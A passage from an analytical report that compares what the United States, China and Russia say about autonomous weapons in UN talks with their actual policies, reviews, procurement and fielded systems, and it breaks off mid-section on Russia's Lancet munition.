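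American votes in the General Assembly have moved in the same direction. The United States supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and voted against the one in 2025. The change of administration is the obvious explanation. The wording may also have mattered, since the 2025 text referred to future negotiations, which a government opposed to a treaty had reason to dislike.

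Even so, the American delegation praised the set of elements in September 2026. According to the UN transcript of the preparatory committee's session, the delegate singled out the characterization of the weapons and the paragraphs on how control and human judgment help users comply with the law. The delegate then listed questions the Group had not had time to settle, such as how existing rules apply in more detail and when states should review modified weapons. The delegate said further work would need "almost certainly a multi-year mandate with more annual sessions", with subgroups for legal and technical questions, and that states could voluntarily exchange information in the meantime on how they apply the law.

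In November the United States proposed a five-year process toward a non-binding text, compared with the two years the Review Conference agreed on. A government might ask for more time because it wants careful rules or because it wants none, so the request for five years is weak evidence of what the United States wants. Its insistence on a non-binding text is stronger evidence, because around 100 countries that wanted binding law criticized it, and a delegation that merely wanted to look cooperative would have avoided that criticism.

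### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised version, gives a definition of an autonomous weapon system similar to the one used in the Geneva talks. The definition expressly includes weapons that attack on their own unless an operator overrides them.

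A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. The chair of the Geneva talks made almost the same distinction in September 2026 when he explained the exception in the elements. The distinction can be hard to apply in combat. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Under the directive, it is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

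An autonomous weapon normally has to pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its users intend, and if it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. The officials also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

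Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials review results instead of plans. The weapon must have been tested under realistic conditions, and tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. If the armed forces later make substantial changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment, it has to go through both stages again.

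Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at equipment such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
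- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

### What the directive permits

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon has no formal definition of this phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The requirement concerns the use of force in general and does not mention individual targets. A commander could therefore satisfy it by deciding where and when to launch a weapon and what kind of target it may attack, even if nobody sees the specific target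 it hits.

The policy does not ban autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon revised it, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, likewise says that, contrary to news reports, American policy does not forbid developing or using such weapons.

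Some of the confusion comes from the Pentagon. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news outlet NOTUS, quotes a department official who said in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong, because "in the loop" usually means that a person approves each attack, and the directive does not require that. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had made this point before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

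Outsiders cannot easily check how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly refused to discuss individual weapons, and little had changed by the time DefenseScoop published *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The three officials who conduct the review may have rejected several weapons or never received an application.

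Just Security infers that the United States does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It knows of no report to the contrary, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly confirmed this. The inference is reasonable, but it is weak because the directive exists partly to authorize such weapons and approvals don't have to be made public.

Several American drones are also close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The Altius, a loitering munition made by the defense company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a possible target, an operator must still decide whether to attack. The military would thus be using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The directive allows this without a senior review if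 the military intends to use the weapon only that way, but commanders need specific approval before using it autonomously.

In Geneva, by contrast, the chair interprets the category as depending on a weapon's capability, whatever its intended use. The Altius probably belongs in the category on that reading. The United States could therefore accept the Geneva characterization and truthfully report that it had fielded no autonomous weapon requiring senior review, while owning many weapons that the elements cover.

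In other respects the directive is stricter than the elements, which lost their references to explainability and traceability in the last week of the talks. The Pentagon requires technology in these weapons to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It also requires legal reviews of modified weapons, a topic on which the American delegate said the Group needed more time. The Pentagon can, however, waive or rewrite the directive without consulting other states. Human Rights Watch counts the United States among the states that weakened the Geneva text, but Washington's own policy suggests that it can accept much of the substance and objects mainly to other states having a say in it.

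### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 on June 5, 2026, in a memorandum known as NSPM-11. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave the secretary of defense, whom it calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update the directive and told the department to review it every year after that. The deadline was September 3, the Thursday of the Group's final week in Geneva.

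No new version was public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the latest one available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it.

The memorandum gives some indication of what the president wanted. Its first aim is to speed up the adoption of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllability" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could weaken or drop the directive's central phrase and still comply, though nothing in the memorandum calls for that change.

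Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He worried that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire, and that adversaries might manipulate poorly tested weapons into causing an incident so that allies would close their bases to American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon briefs allies before autonomous weapons enter or cross their territory. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less concerned and told NOTUS that the military would put reliability first. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't attack their own troops, but this protects civilians less, because civilian deaths don't make a weapon less useful to the unit that fires it.

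Annual reviews also have an advantage, because a policy that had gone more than ten years between its first two versions was likely to fall behind the technology. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon needs updating, because the software that combines sensor data and selects targets now matters as much as the drone that delivers the explosive. But a rule that the department reopens every year is a weaker commitment to Congress and to other governments.

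### From Replicator to an Autonomous Warfare Command

The current buildup began with Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. The program aimed to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported that it faced "immense technological and personnel challenges". By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds of systems. The department moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under U.S. Special Operations Command.

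The Group had a budget of $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration then requested about $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, roughly 240 times as much. That comparison is misleading in two ways. The new figure covers unmanned systems of every kind, including remotely piloted drones. And most of the money was to come through reconciliation, a procedure outside the ordinary annual spending bills that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority. Until Congress passes such a measure, the request shows only what the administration wants to buy.

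Hegseth also reorganized procurement in July 2026, creating a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department, according to Williams's *Under new management* (2026). The Department of War's founding memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, cites a 2025 presidential order to buy low-cost drones made in the United States. That order is about industrial capacity at least as much as autonomy.

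On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular kind of mission. Two weeks later Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service would set up its own component.

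The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planning memo that Vincent obtained, dated November 30. The planners want to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and reach initial operating capability by October 1. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the planners wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. They described the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which could mean either remotely piloted drones or weapons that choose their own targets.

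There is less direct evidence of offensive weapons that select targets on their own. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to develop autonomous armed jet skis that could eventually do so. The Pentagon's preparations fit a future in which such weapons are common, since operators cannot easily fly several thousand drones individually, especially when the enemy jams the radio link. But the budget for such a future would look much like the budget for a large purchase of remotely piloted drones.

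### The dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute in February 2026 gives a better idea of what the Pentagon wants to be free to do. It wanted unrestricted access to the AI models of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

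Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current frontier AI was not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

The dispute was about future uses. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon. NOTUS mentions reports that Claude helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but planning software of this kind is not an autonomous weapon.

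The Pentagon risked losing a supplier whose models it already used rather than accept a contract that excluded fully autonomous weapons. A military that had ruled out such weapons would have lost nothing by accepting. The Pentagon may have objected partly because it did not want any company to decide how the armed forces fight, which would explain why it opposed a limit on something it was not doing. Even so, it accepted that risk to keep the option open, which makes the dispute better evidence of its intentions than a speech in Geneva.

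NSPM-11 later turned the Pentagon's side of the argument into general policy without naming Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. These rules will make it much harder for an AI company to keep its models out of autonomous weapons once it has sold them to the military.

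### Congress and the Pentagon's own guidelines

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, which would stop a defense secretary from rewriting them alone. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). According to NOTUS, provisions in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, which had not yet reached the floor, would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon or plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". They would also require the military to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

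The bill leaves "appropriate" as vague as the directive does. Its reporting requirements might matter more, because they would give some legislators the information that the Pentagon has withheld from reporters. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defense act for fiscal 2026 already contains a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons.

Even the senators who want more oversight are not trying to ban the weapons. Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) to strengthen the Pentagon's reviews, and the bill's official description begins with a policy on "maximizing autonomy and artificial intelligence systems". The debate in Washington is mostly about testing and reporting, so a treaty with prohibitions would face opposition beyond that of any one president.

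An audit published in October 2026 offers some evidence of how the Pentagon treats its own voluntary standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Some of these identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. The GAO asked whether the teams followed six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo.

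Most teams had taken at least first steps, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The audit shows that the department had not paid for enough staff to put its own principles into practice. It cannot show that anyone evaded Directive 3000.09, a stronger instrument than a memo, because it covered only ten projects, some were at an early stage, and the GAO did not limit its selection to autonomous weapons.

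In a speech in January 2026, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### Whether Washington broke a promise

Of the four possible findings, "words and program agree" fits the United States best. Its diplomats oppose a binding treaty, its directive permits autonomous weapons, and its defense department is requesting a large sum for systems that could include them. Critics may think the policy dangerous, but this evidence does not show hypocrisy, because the United States never promised to forgo these weapons.

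The official's claim that a human is always in the loop is an exception. Taken literally, it means that American policy requires a person to approve every attack, which is not true. Perhaps the official was describing current practice and cited the directive carelessly. If so, the Pentagon could say openly that it has fielded no offensive weapon that selects its own targets, but it has not done so. That would be more useful than another assurance that a human is in the loop.

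Washington did promise a process of legal review, testing, senior approval and appropriate human judgment. No public evidence shows that it has approved a weapon in breach of that process, but the reviews are secret, so a breach could easily go unnoticed. The process is also easy to undo, as the president showed by ordering a rewrite with a single sentence in a memorandum. Other governments can take the American refusal of a treaty as sincere, but they have much less reason to rely on the safeguards Washington offers instead, at least until they can read the new directive and see whether it still requires human judgment.

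## China: support for a ban on use, defined narrowly

China is the only one of the three leading military powers to say it wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The proposal left states free to develop and build these weapons, and China defines them so strictly that hardly any real weapon qualifies.

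### The announcement of April 2018

*Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), an account of the session for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, lists China among 26 states calling for a ban. China's support stood out because the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel explicitly rejected new law at the same meeting. When campaigners asked what that support covered, the Chinese delegation replied that China favored a ban on using the weapons but not on developing or producing them.

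*China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) reports that in 2016 China called for a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, like the one on blinding lasers. The laser protocol is a partial precedent for a ban limited to use, since it forbids states to use or transfer the lasers but not to develop them. But few armies had bought blinding lasers when states banned them. A country that spends years stockpiling autonomous weapons can break a ban on use on the first day of a war, and rivals who know this will want stockpiles of their own.

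A few days before the announcement, China had submitted a more cautious position paper, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7. As Kania points out, China dropped the 2016 call for a protocol in this paper and asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". It also set out its definition.

### The five characteristics

The same five characteristics appear, nearly unchanged, in the 2018 paper and in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), document CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6:

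- lethality, meaning that the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill;
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control at any point during the task;
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, meaning that it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

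In 2022 China proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. States could prohibit the unacceptable ones, which have all five characteristics, through a legal instrument modeled on the laser protocol. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous if they complied with humanitarian law, remained under human control and could be "suspended by human beings at any time". Each country would decide how to regulate them.

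The proposed ban would cover only weapons that have all five characteristics. The table applies this test to five weapons.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that an operator can recall | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Drone swarm with an abort command | Yes | No | No | No | Possibly |
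| Ship-defense gun | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Anti-radar munition with no radio link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drifting contact mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The loitering munition falls outside the ban because its operator can call it back, even if it finds its own target and the operator never uses the command. A swarm with an abort command also falls outside it, although no one could follow what several hundred drones are doing. But the command works only while the radio link does, and China has not explained whether people can still suspend a swarm "at any time" when an enemy is jamming it. The ship's gun fires by itself, but it too falls outside the ban because the crew can switch it off and it is built to shoot at incoming missiles.

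The last two rows are harder cases. Operators cannot recall an anti-radar munition that has no radio link, but it attacks only radars and does not learn. A drifting mine explodes against any hull that touches it and has four of the characteristics. China would probably not count the mine as an autonomous weapon, because it wants the talks to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones. Even if China did, the mine would fall outside the ban.

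The ban would cover only lethal machines that nobody could stop, that killed indiscriminately and that taught themselves abilities their designers had not foreseen. An army would have little reason to order such a weapon, because it would endanger the army's own soldiers. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, and the Pentagon's directive would normally keep such a machine out of service, although the United States opposes a treaty. A ban on this category would have almost no depth, in the sense used by Downs and his colleagues. The fifth condition, that the weapon learn in unforeseen ways, is especially hard to meet. Engineers cannot easily design a weapon to exceed their own expectations, and a government could always claim that it had expected whatever the weapon did.

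China's paper also has no rule for weapons that fall between its two categories, such as the anti-radar munition. This munition lacks two of the five characteristics that define an unacceptable weapon, but nobody can suspend it, so it does not qualify as acceptable. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an analysis published at the US military academy at West Point, takes China to mean that any weapon lacking even one of the five characteristics may go ahead with "appropriate" human involvement. That would allow weapons that a person only supervises, and many that China is developing.

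China may have meant the list as a starting point, since it wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons were "not limited to" these five and invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, a longer list would make the ban even narrower.

The Chinese military uses a much broader definition. Kania quotes its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Many weapons could meet that description. Chinese officers were therefore familiar with a broader concept years before China's diplomats proposed the narrow one.

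### From 2021 to the Review Conference

Chinese diplomats have also asked other governments to hold back. Ambassador Li Song presented a position paper on military AI in December 2021 and said that "countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", the South China Morning Post reported. China repeated the appeal at the UN in October 2025. It has never turned the appeal into a limit on its own development, and in 2018 it expressly kept development out of the proposed ban.

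*Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". China first wants consensus on how to characterize the weapons and what the rules would cover. Since the CCW works by consensus, China can itself decide whether that condition is met.

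A week later, China abstained when the General Assembly's First Committee voted on the resolution that looked toward future negotiations, according to the Lieber Institute, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The UN library's catalog lists China as a sponsor of the version the General Assembly adopted in December, but it also lists Russia, which had opposed the text in committee. The entry is therefore probably a mistake and is poor evidence that China changed its position.

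China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, called the convention the most appropriate forum for the subject and asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It did not call for a ban, and it devoted more space to China's help with clearing land mines. China had also said little at two days of UN consultations in New York in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers shows one intervention by China and seven by Austria. But the United States also spoke only once, and China may have preferred to keep the subject in Geneva.

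China's refusal to sign the declaration at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 fits the same pattern of supporting rules in general and avoiding particular texts. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays a commentator's explanation that the United States and China feared rivals would break commitments nobody could verify, and found the declaration too general to be worth signing. The fear of cheating is also a serious objection to a treaty, especially to the ban China proposed, because an inspector would have trouble showing that a weapon had no abort command.

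At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, China's delegate spoke for under a minute. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate welcomed the Group's adoption of its report by consensus, supported "continuous development of rules" within the convention and hoped that the Review Conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate". That phrase could describe either a mandate to negotiate, which Austria requested, or a mandate for more discussion, which Russia requested.

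However, China joined the consensus on the elements and so accepted a far broader description of the weapons than its own. On the chair's reading, a weapon is in the category if it has the relevant capability, and nobody has to show that it is unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to evolve. This was a real but limited concession on what the talks cover, since China can still argue that only weapons with all five characteristics should be banned.

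In November China was among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the final night and attributes the weakening of the text to those two countries, without mentioning China. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until it disappeared from the text at around 3:30 a.m. China could therefore express support without having to either accept a negotiating mandate or block one in front of the states that wanted it.

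### What the Chinese military buys

The best public evidence of the military's priorities is its purchase notices. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about half a percent of the total. The military was mainly buying AI for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment needs maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. They estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

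Target recognition is the closest of these uses to an autonomous weapon, though even that software may only highlight objects for an operator. The contracts are good evidence that the military is paying for the components, but they do not show that it has assembled them into weapons that attack by themselves.

A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), covered 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but private firms and civilian universities also won many contracts. The two studies covered periods of different lengths and collected their samples differently, so the later study's larger count does not by itself show growth. Both relied on public notices, which leave out secret purchases, the ones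 most likely to include sensitive weapons.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that military tenders had begun to mention DeepSeek, a family of commercial Chinese language models. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a vehicle that used DeepSeek to perform combat-support tasks autonomously at up to 50 kilometers an hour. Neither the tenders nor the presentation proves that soldiers have the vehicle. Driving supplies to the front also involves no decision to attack.

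### Weapons on parade and weapons in service

In the 1990s China bought Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that searches an area for enemy radars, chooses one and dives onto it without further orders. In 2017 the Chinese military paraded a very similar Chinese-made munition, the ASN-301. These are the anti-radar munitions listed in the table, so the clearest example of an autonomous weapon in China's arsenal falls outside the ban that China proposed.

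The evidence on newer systems comes largely from displays and tests. The GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft, appeared in Beijing's 2019 parade, and several other uncrewed combat aircraft appeared in the September 2025 parade. A parade can't show whether an aircraft's software can select a target or whether anyone has authorized it to do so.

Public evidence on swarms is similar. A state-owned electronics company flew 119 small drones together in 2017. Kania reports that on the day of the 2018 announcement in Geneva, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, including ideas for using them in combat. The timing looks bad, but the contest did not contradict the announcement, because the delegation had exempted development. The contest is evidence of research and ambition rather than of a weapon in service.

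Chinese companies have sold many armed drones abroad, including the Wing Loong and CH-4, but crews fly these remotely. In November 2019, Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones they advertised as fully autonomous and capable of lethal strikes. Esper had an interest in portraying China as reckless, and the manufacturers had an interest in exaggerating what their drones could do. The claim still matters for China's diplomacy because a ban on use alone would leave exporters free to sell such weapons. The laser protocol that China cites as its model also forbids transfers.

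Legal reviews are supposed to identify weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law before an army fields them. China is a party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires such reviews, but the Lieber Institute notes that China reveals very little about how it conducts them. Other major powers also reveal very little about their reviews.

### Ambiguity, control or standing

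China is best understood as supporting a ban defined so narrowly that its own program falls outside it. It called for a treaty but did not offer to disarm alone, excluded development from the start, and published a definition that few weapons could meet. Nothing in the public record shows that it has broken its word. But someone who heard the 2018 speech and had not read the working papers could have badly misjudged what China was prepared to give up. British, French and German officials have also renounced "fully autonomous" weapons under narrow definitions.

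Kania explains China's position as strategic ambiguity. The Chinese military has a concept of "legal warfare", the use of law to restrict an adversary and undermine its legitimacy. China may hope that siding with the supporters of a ban will increase pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion on such weapons, while keeping its own options open. This would explain why the speeches are broader than the papers. However, the explanation depends on a general account of Chinese military thinking. Kania presents it as a possibility worth considering and cites no document showing that Beijing planned it.

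She also gives a reason to think part of the position is sincere. China's military command is highly centralized and reluctant to give even human subordinates much freedom, so it is unlikely to give a machine more. The armed forces must also protect the Communist Party's rule. Chinese censors have already dealt with unpredictable software, including a chatbot that went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the party. Three of the five characteristics (the absence of human control, the impossibility of termination and evolution beyond expectations) describe a weapon that its commanders no longer control.

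Concern about control can therefore be sincere even if the proposed ban would not restrict China's plans, since a government that fears runaway weapons would not intend to build them and would gladly prohibit them everywhere. But a government worried mainly about losing control would have proposed banning every weapon that nobody can stop, whereas China's ban would cover such a weapon only if it is also indiscriminate and able to learn.

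A third explanation is that China wants credit with the many states that support a treaty, particularly developing countries, and has found a way to get it while giving up little. The conditions it attaches to negotiations, its abstention in 2025 and its noncommittal statement in September 2026 all fit this explanation well. All three explanations could be true, since a government can fear losing control of its weapons, value ambiguity and want credit at the same time. The evidence favors a mixture in which China's concern about control is real but has little effect on what it does in the talks.

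By Trager's reasoning, the delegation's most credible statement in 2018 was its reply to the campaigners that it did not oppose developing autonomous weapons. An insincere state seeking only their approval would have left them believing that it did. By correcting them, China gave up some of that approval and disclosed that it intended to keep building these weapons.

The drafting in 2027 and 2028 could show more clearly than another speech which explanation is right. If China agreed to prohibit any weapon that people cannot stop, whether or not the weapon learns or kills indiscriminately, China would be accepting a limit on munitions like the Harpy. If it insists that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, other governments will have good reason to treat its support for a ban as empty talk.

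## Russia and Ukraine: diplomacy and weapons in the same war

Russia opposes any binding instrument on autonomous weapons and any moratorium on building or using them. China's delegates have remained open to some kind of ban, but Russia's have rejected every version. Ukraine has said much less. Since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, the two armies have jammed each other's drones so heavily that both have an urgent reason to let software finish an attack when the operator loses contact.

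### What Russia refuses

In November 2023 the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted on its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The American delegate said only that the time was "not right" to begin negotiating a treaty. Russia went further, opposing "any international legally binding instrument" and any moratorium on developing or using the weapons, or even on "the technologies used to create them", according to the official record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023).

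The delegate argued that autonomous weapons can be more efficient than human operators and make fewer errors, and that existing law needs no update. The delegate also said that appeals to humanity, public conscience and human rights could not by themselves justify a ban. The claim about errors may well be true of some tasks, such as shooting down missiles, but the delegate gave no error rates and cited only presentations at earlier sessions in Geneva.

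A year later Russia voted against ten paragraphs of the next resolution, up from four in 2023. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) repeats the earlier arguments and adds an objection to "artificial deadlines". It also opposes informal consultations in New York, arguing that they could undermine the Geneva talks. In a working paper from the same year, Russia argued that the Group of Governmental Experts must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defense interests under the consensus rule, according to Jurist's summary. The United Nations reported that in December 2025 Russia was one of five states to vote against a broader resolution on military AI, which arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva.

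In September 2026 the Russian delegate told the committee preparing the Review Conference that Russia's position "remains unchanged". According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate called human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but said that each state should decide its "specific forms and methods". One army could take this to mean that a person approves every strike, and another that a person chooses a district and a launch time. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is almost as open to interpretation, but the Pentagon attaches a written review procedure to it.

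Russia's explanations of its votes are better evidence of its motives than the votes themselves, because Russia votes no so often. At the same meeting in November 2023, it alone voted against resolutions on the cluster munitions and land mine treaties. A delegation that wanted to annoy the sponsors could have voted the same way on autonomous weapons even if it had no program to protect. Such a delegation would have had less reason to object specifically to limits on development, since China had shown in 2018 that a state could get some credit for endorsing a ban on use while exempting development.

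### Blocking meetings in the forum it prefers

Russia calls the CCW the only suitable place to discuss these weapons. It has also repeatedly disrupted CCW meetings, usually by objecting to observers (organizations that may speak but have no say in decisions).

At the annual meeting of the parties in November 2023, Russia's objections led to an "unprecedented situation" in which the whole meeting was held informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. States negotiated the final document behind closed doors. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that Russia again refused the next year to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers. The parties kept their 2025 meeting to 31 minutes and skipped the general debate,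 Reaching Critical Will noted.

The dispute returned in the week before the Review Conference of November 2026, when two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on unexploded munitions, ended without adopting their agendas. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), Russia's conditions were that observers could speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state complained of a breach, the whole segment had to stop. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected to the conditions. On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

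Russia's main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which has used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The dispute therefore may have had little to do with autonomous weapons at first. Russia also stalled the two smaller meetings, where it had no autonomous weapons treaty to block.

The last night of the conference is better evidence of what Russia wants. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that favors a treaty, says the treaty's supporters gave way in stages. Their "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". By two in the morning it was "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well as to the word "negotiate", and that phrase disappeared too. If Russia's only worry had been a legal obligation, it could have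 accepted the 2 a.m. text and refused a binding version later. In the hallways, delegates said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. That claim may have been true or a bargaining tactic.

### Russian weapons and the claims made for them

Russia's best-known loitering munition is the Lancet, which ZALA, a company in the Kalashnikov group, first showed in 2019. Russian forces have used it in Ukraine since 2022, mainly against artillery, air defenses and vehicles. Usually a separate reconnaissance drone finds the target and an operator steers the Lancet by video. Ukrainian technicians who took captured Lancets apart found a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson TX2, which can run software that recognizes objects in images. Some strike videos also show a box closing around a vehicle, a sign that the software is tracking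 it. The computer and the videos are good evidence that the Lancet can follow a target, but only weak evidence that it chooses targets itself.

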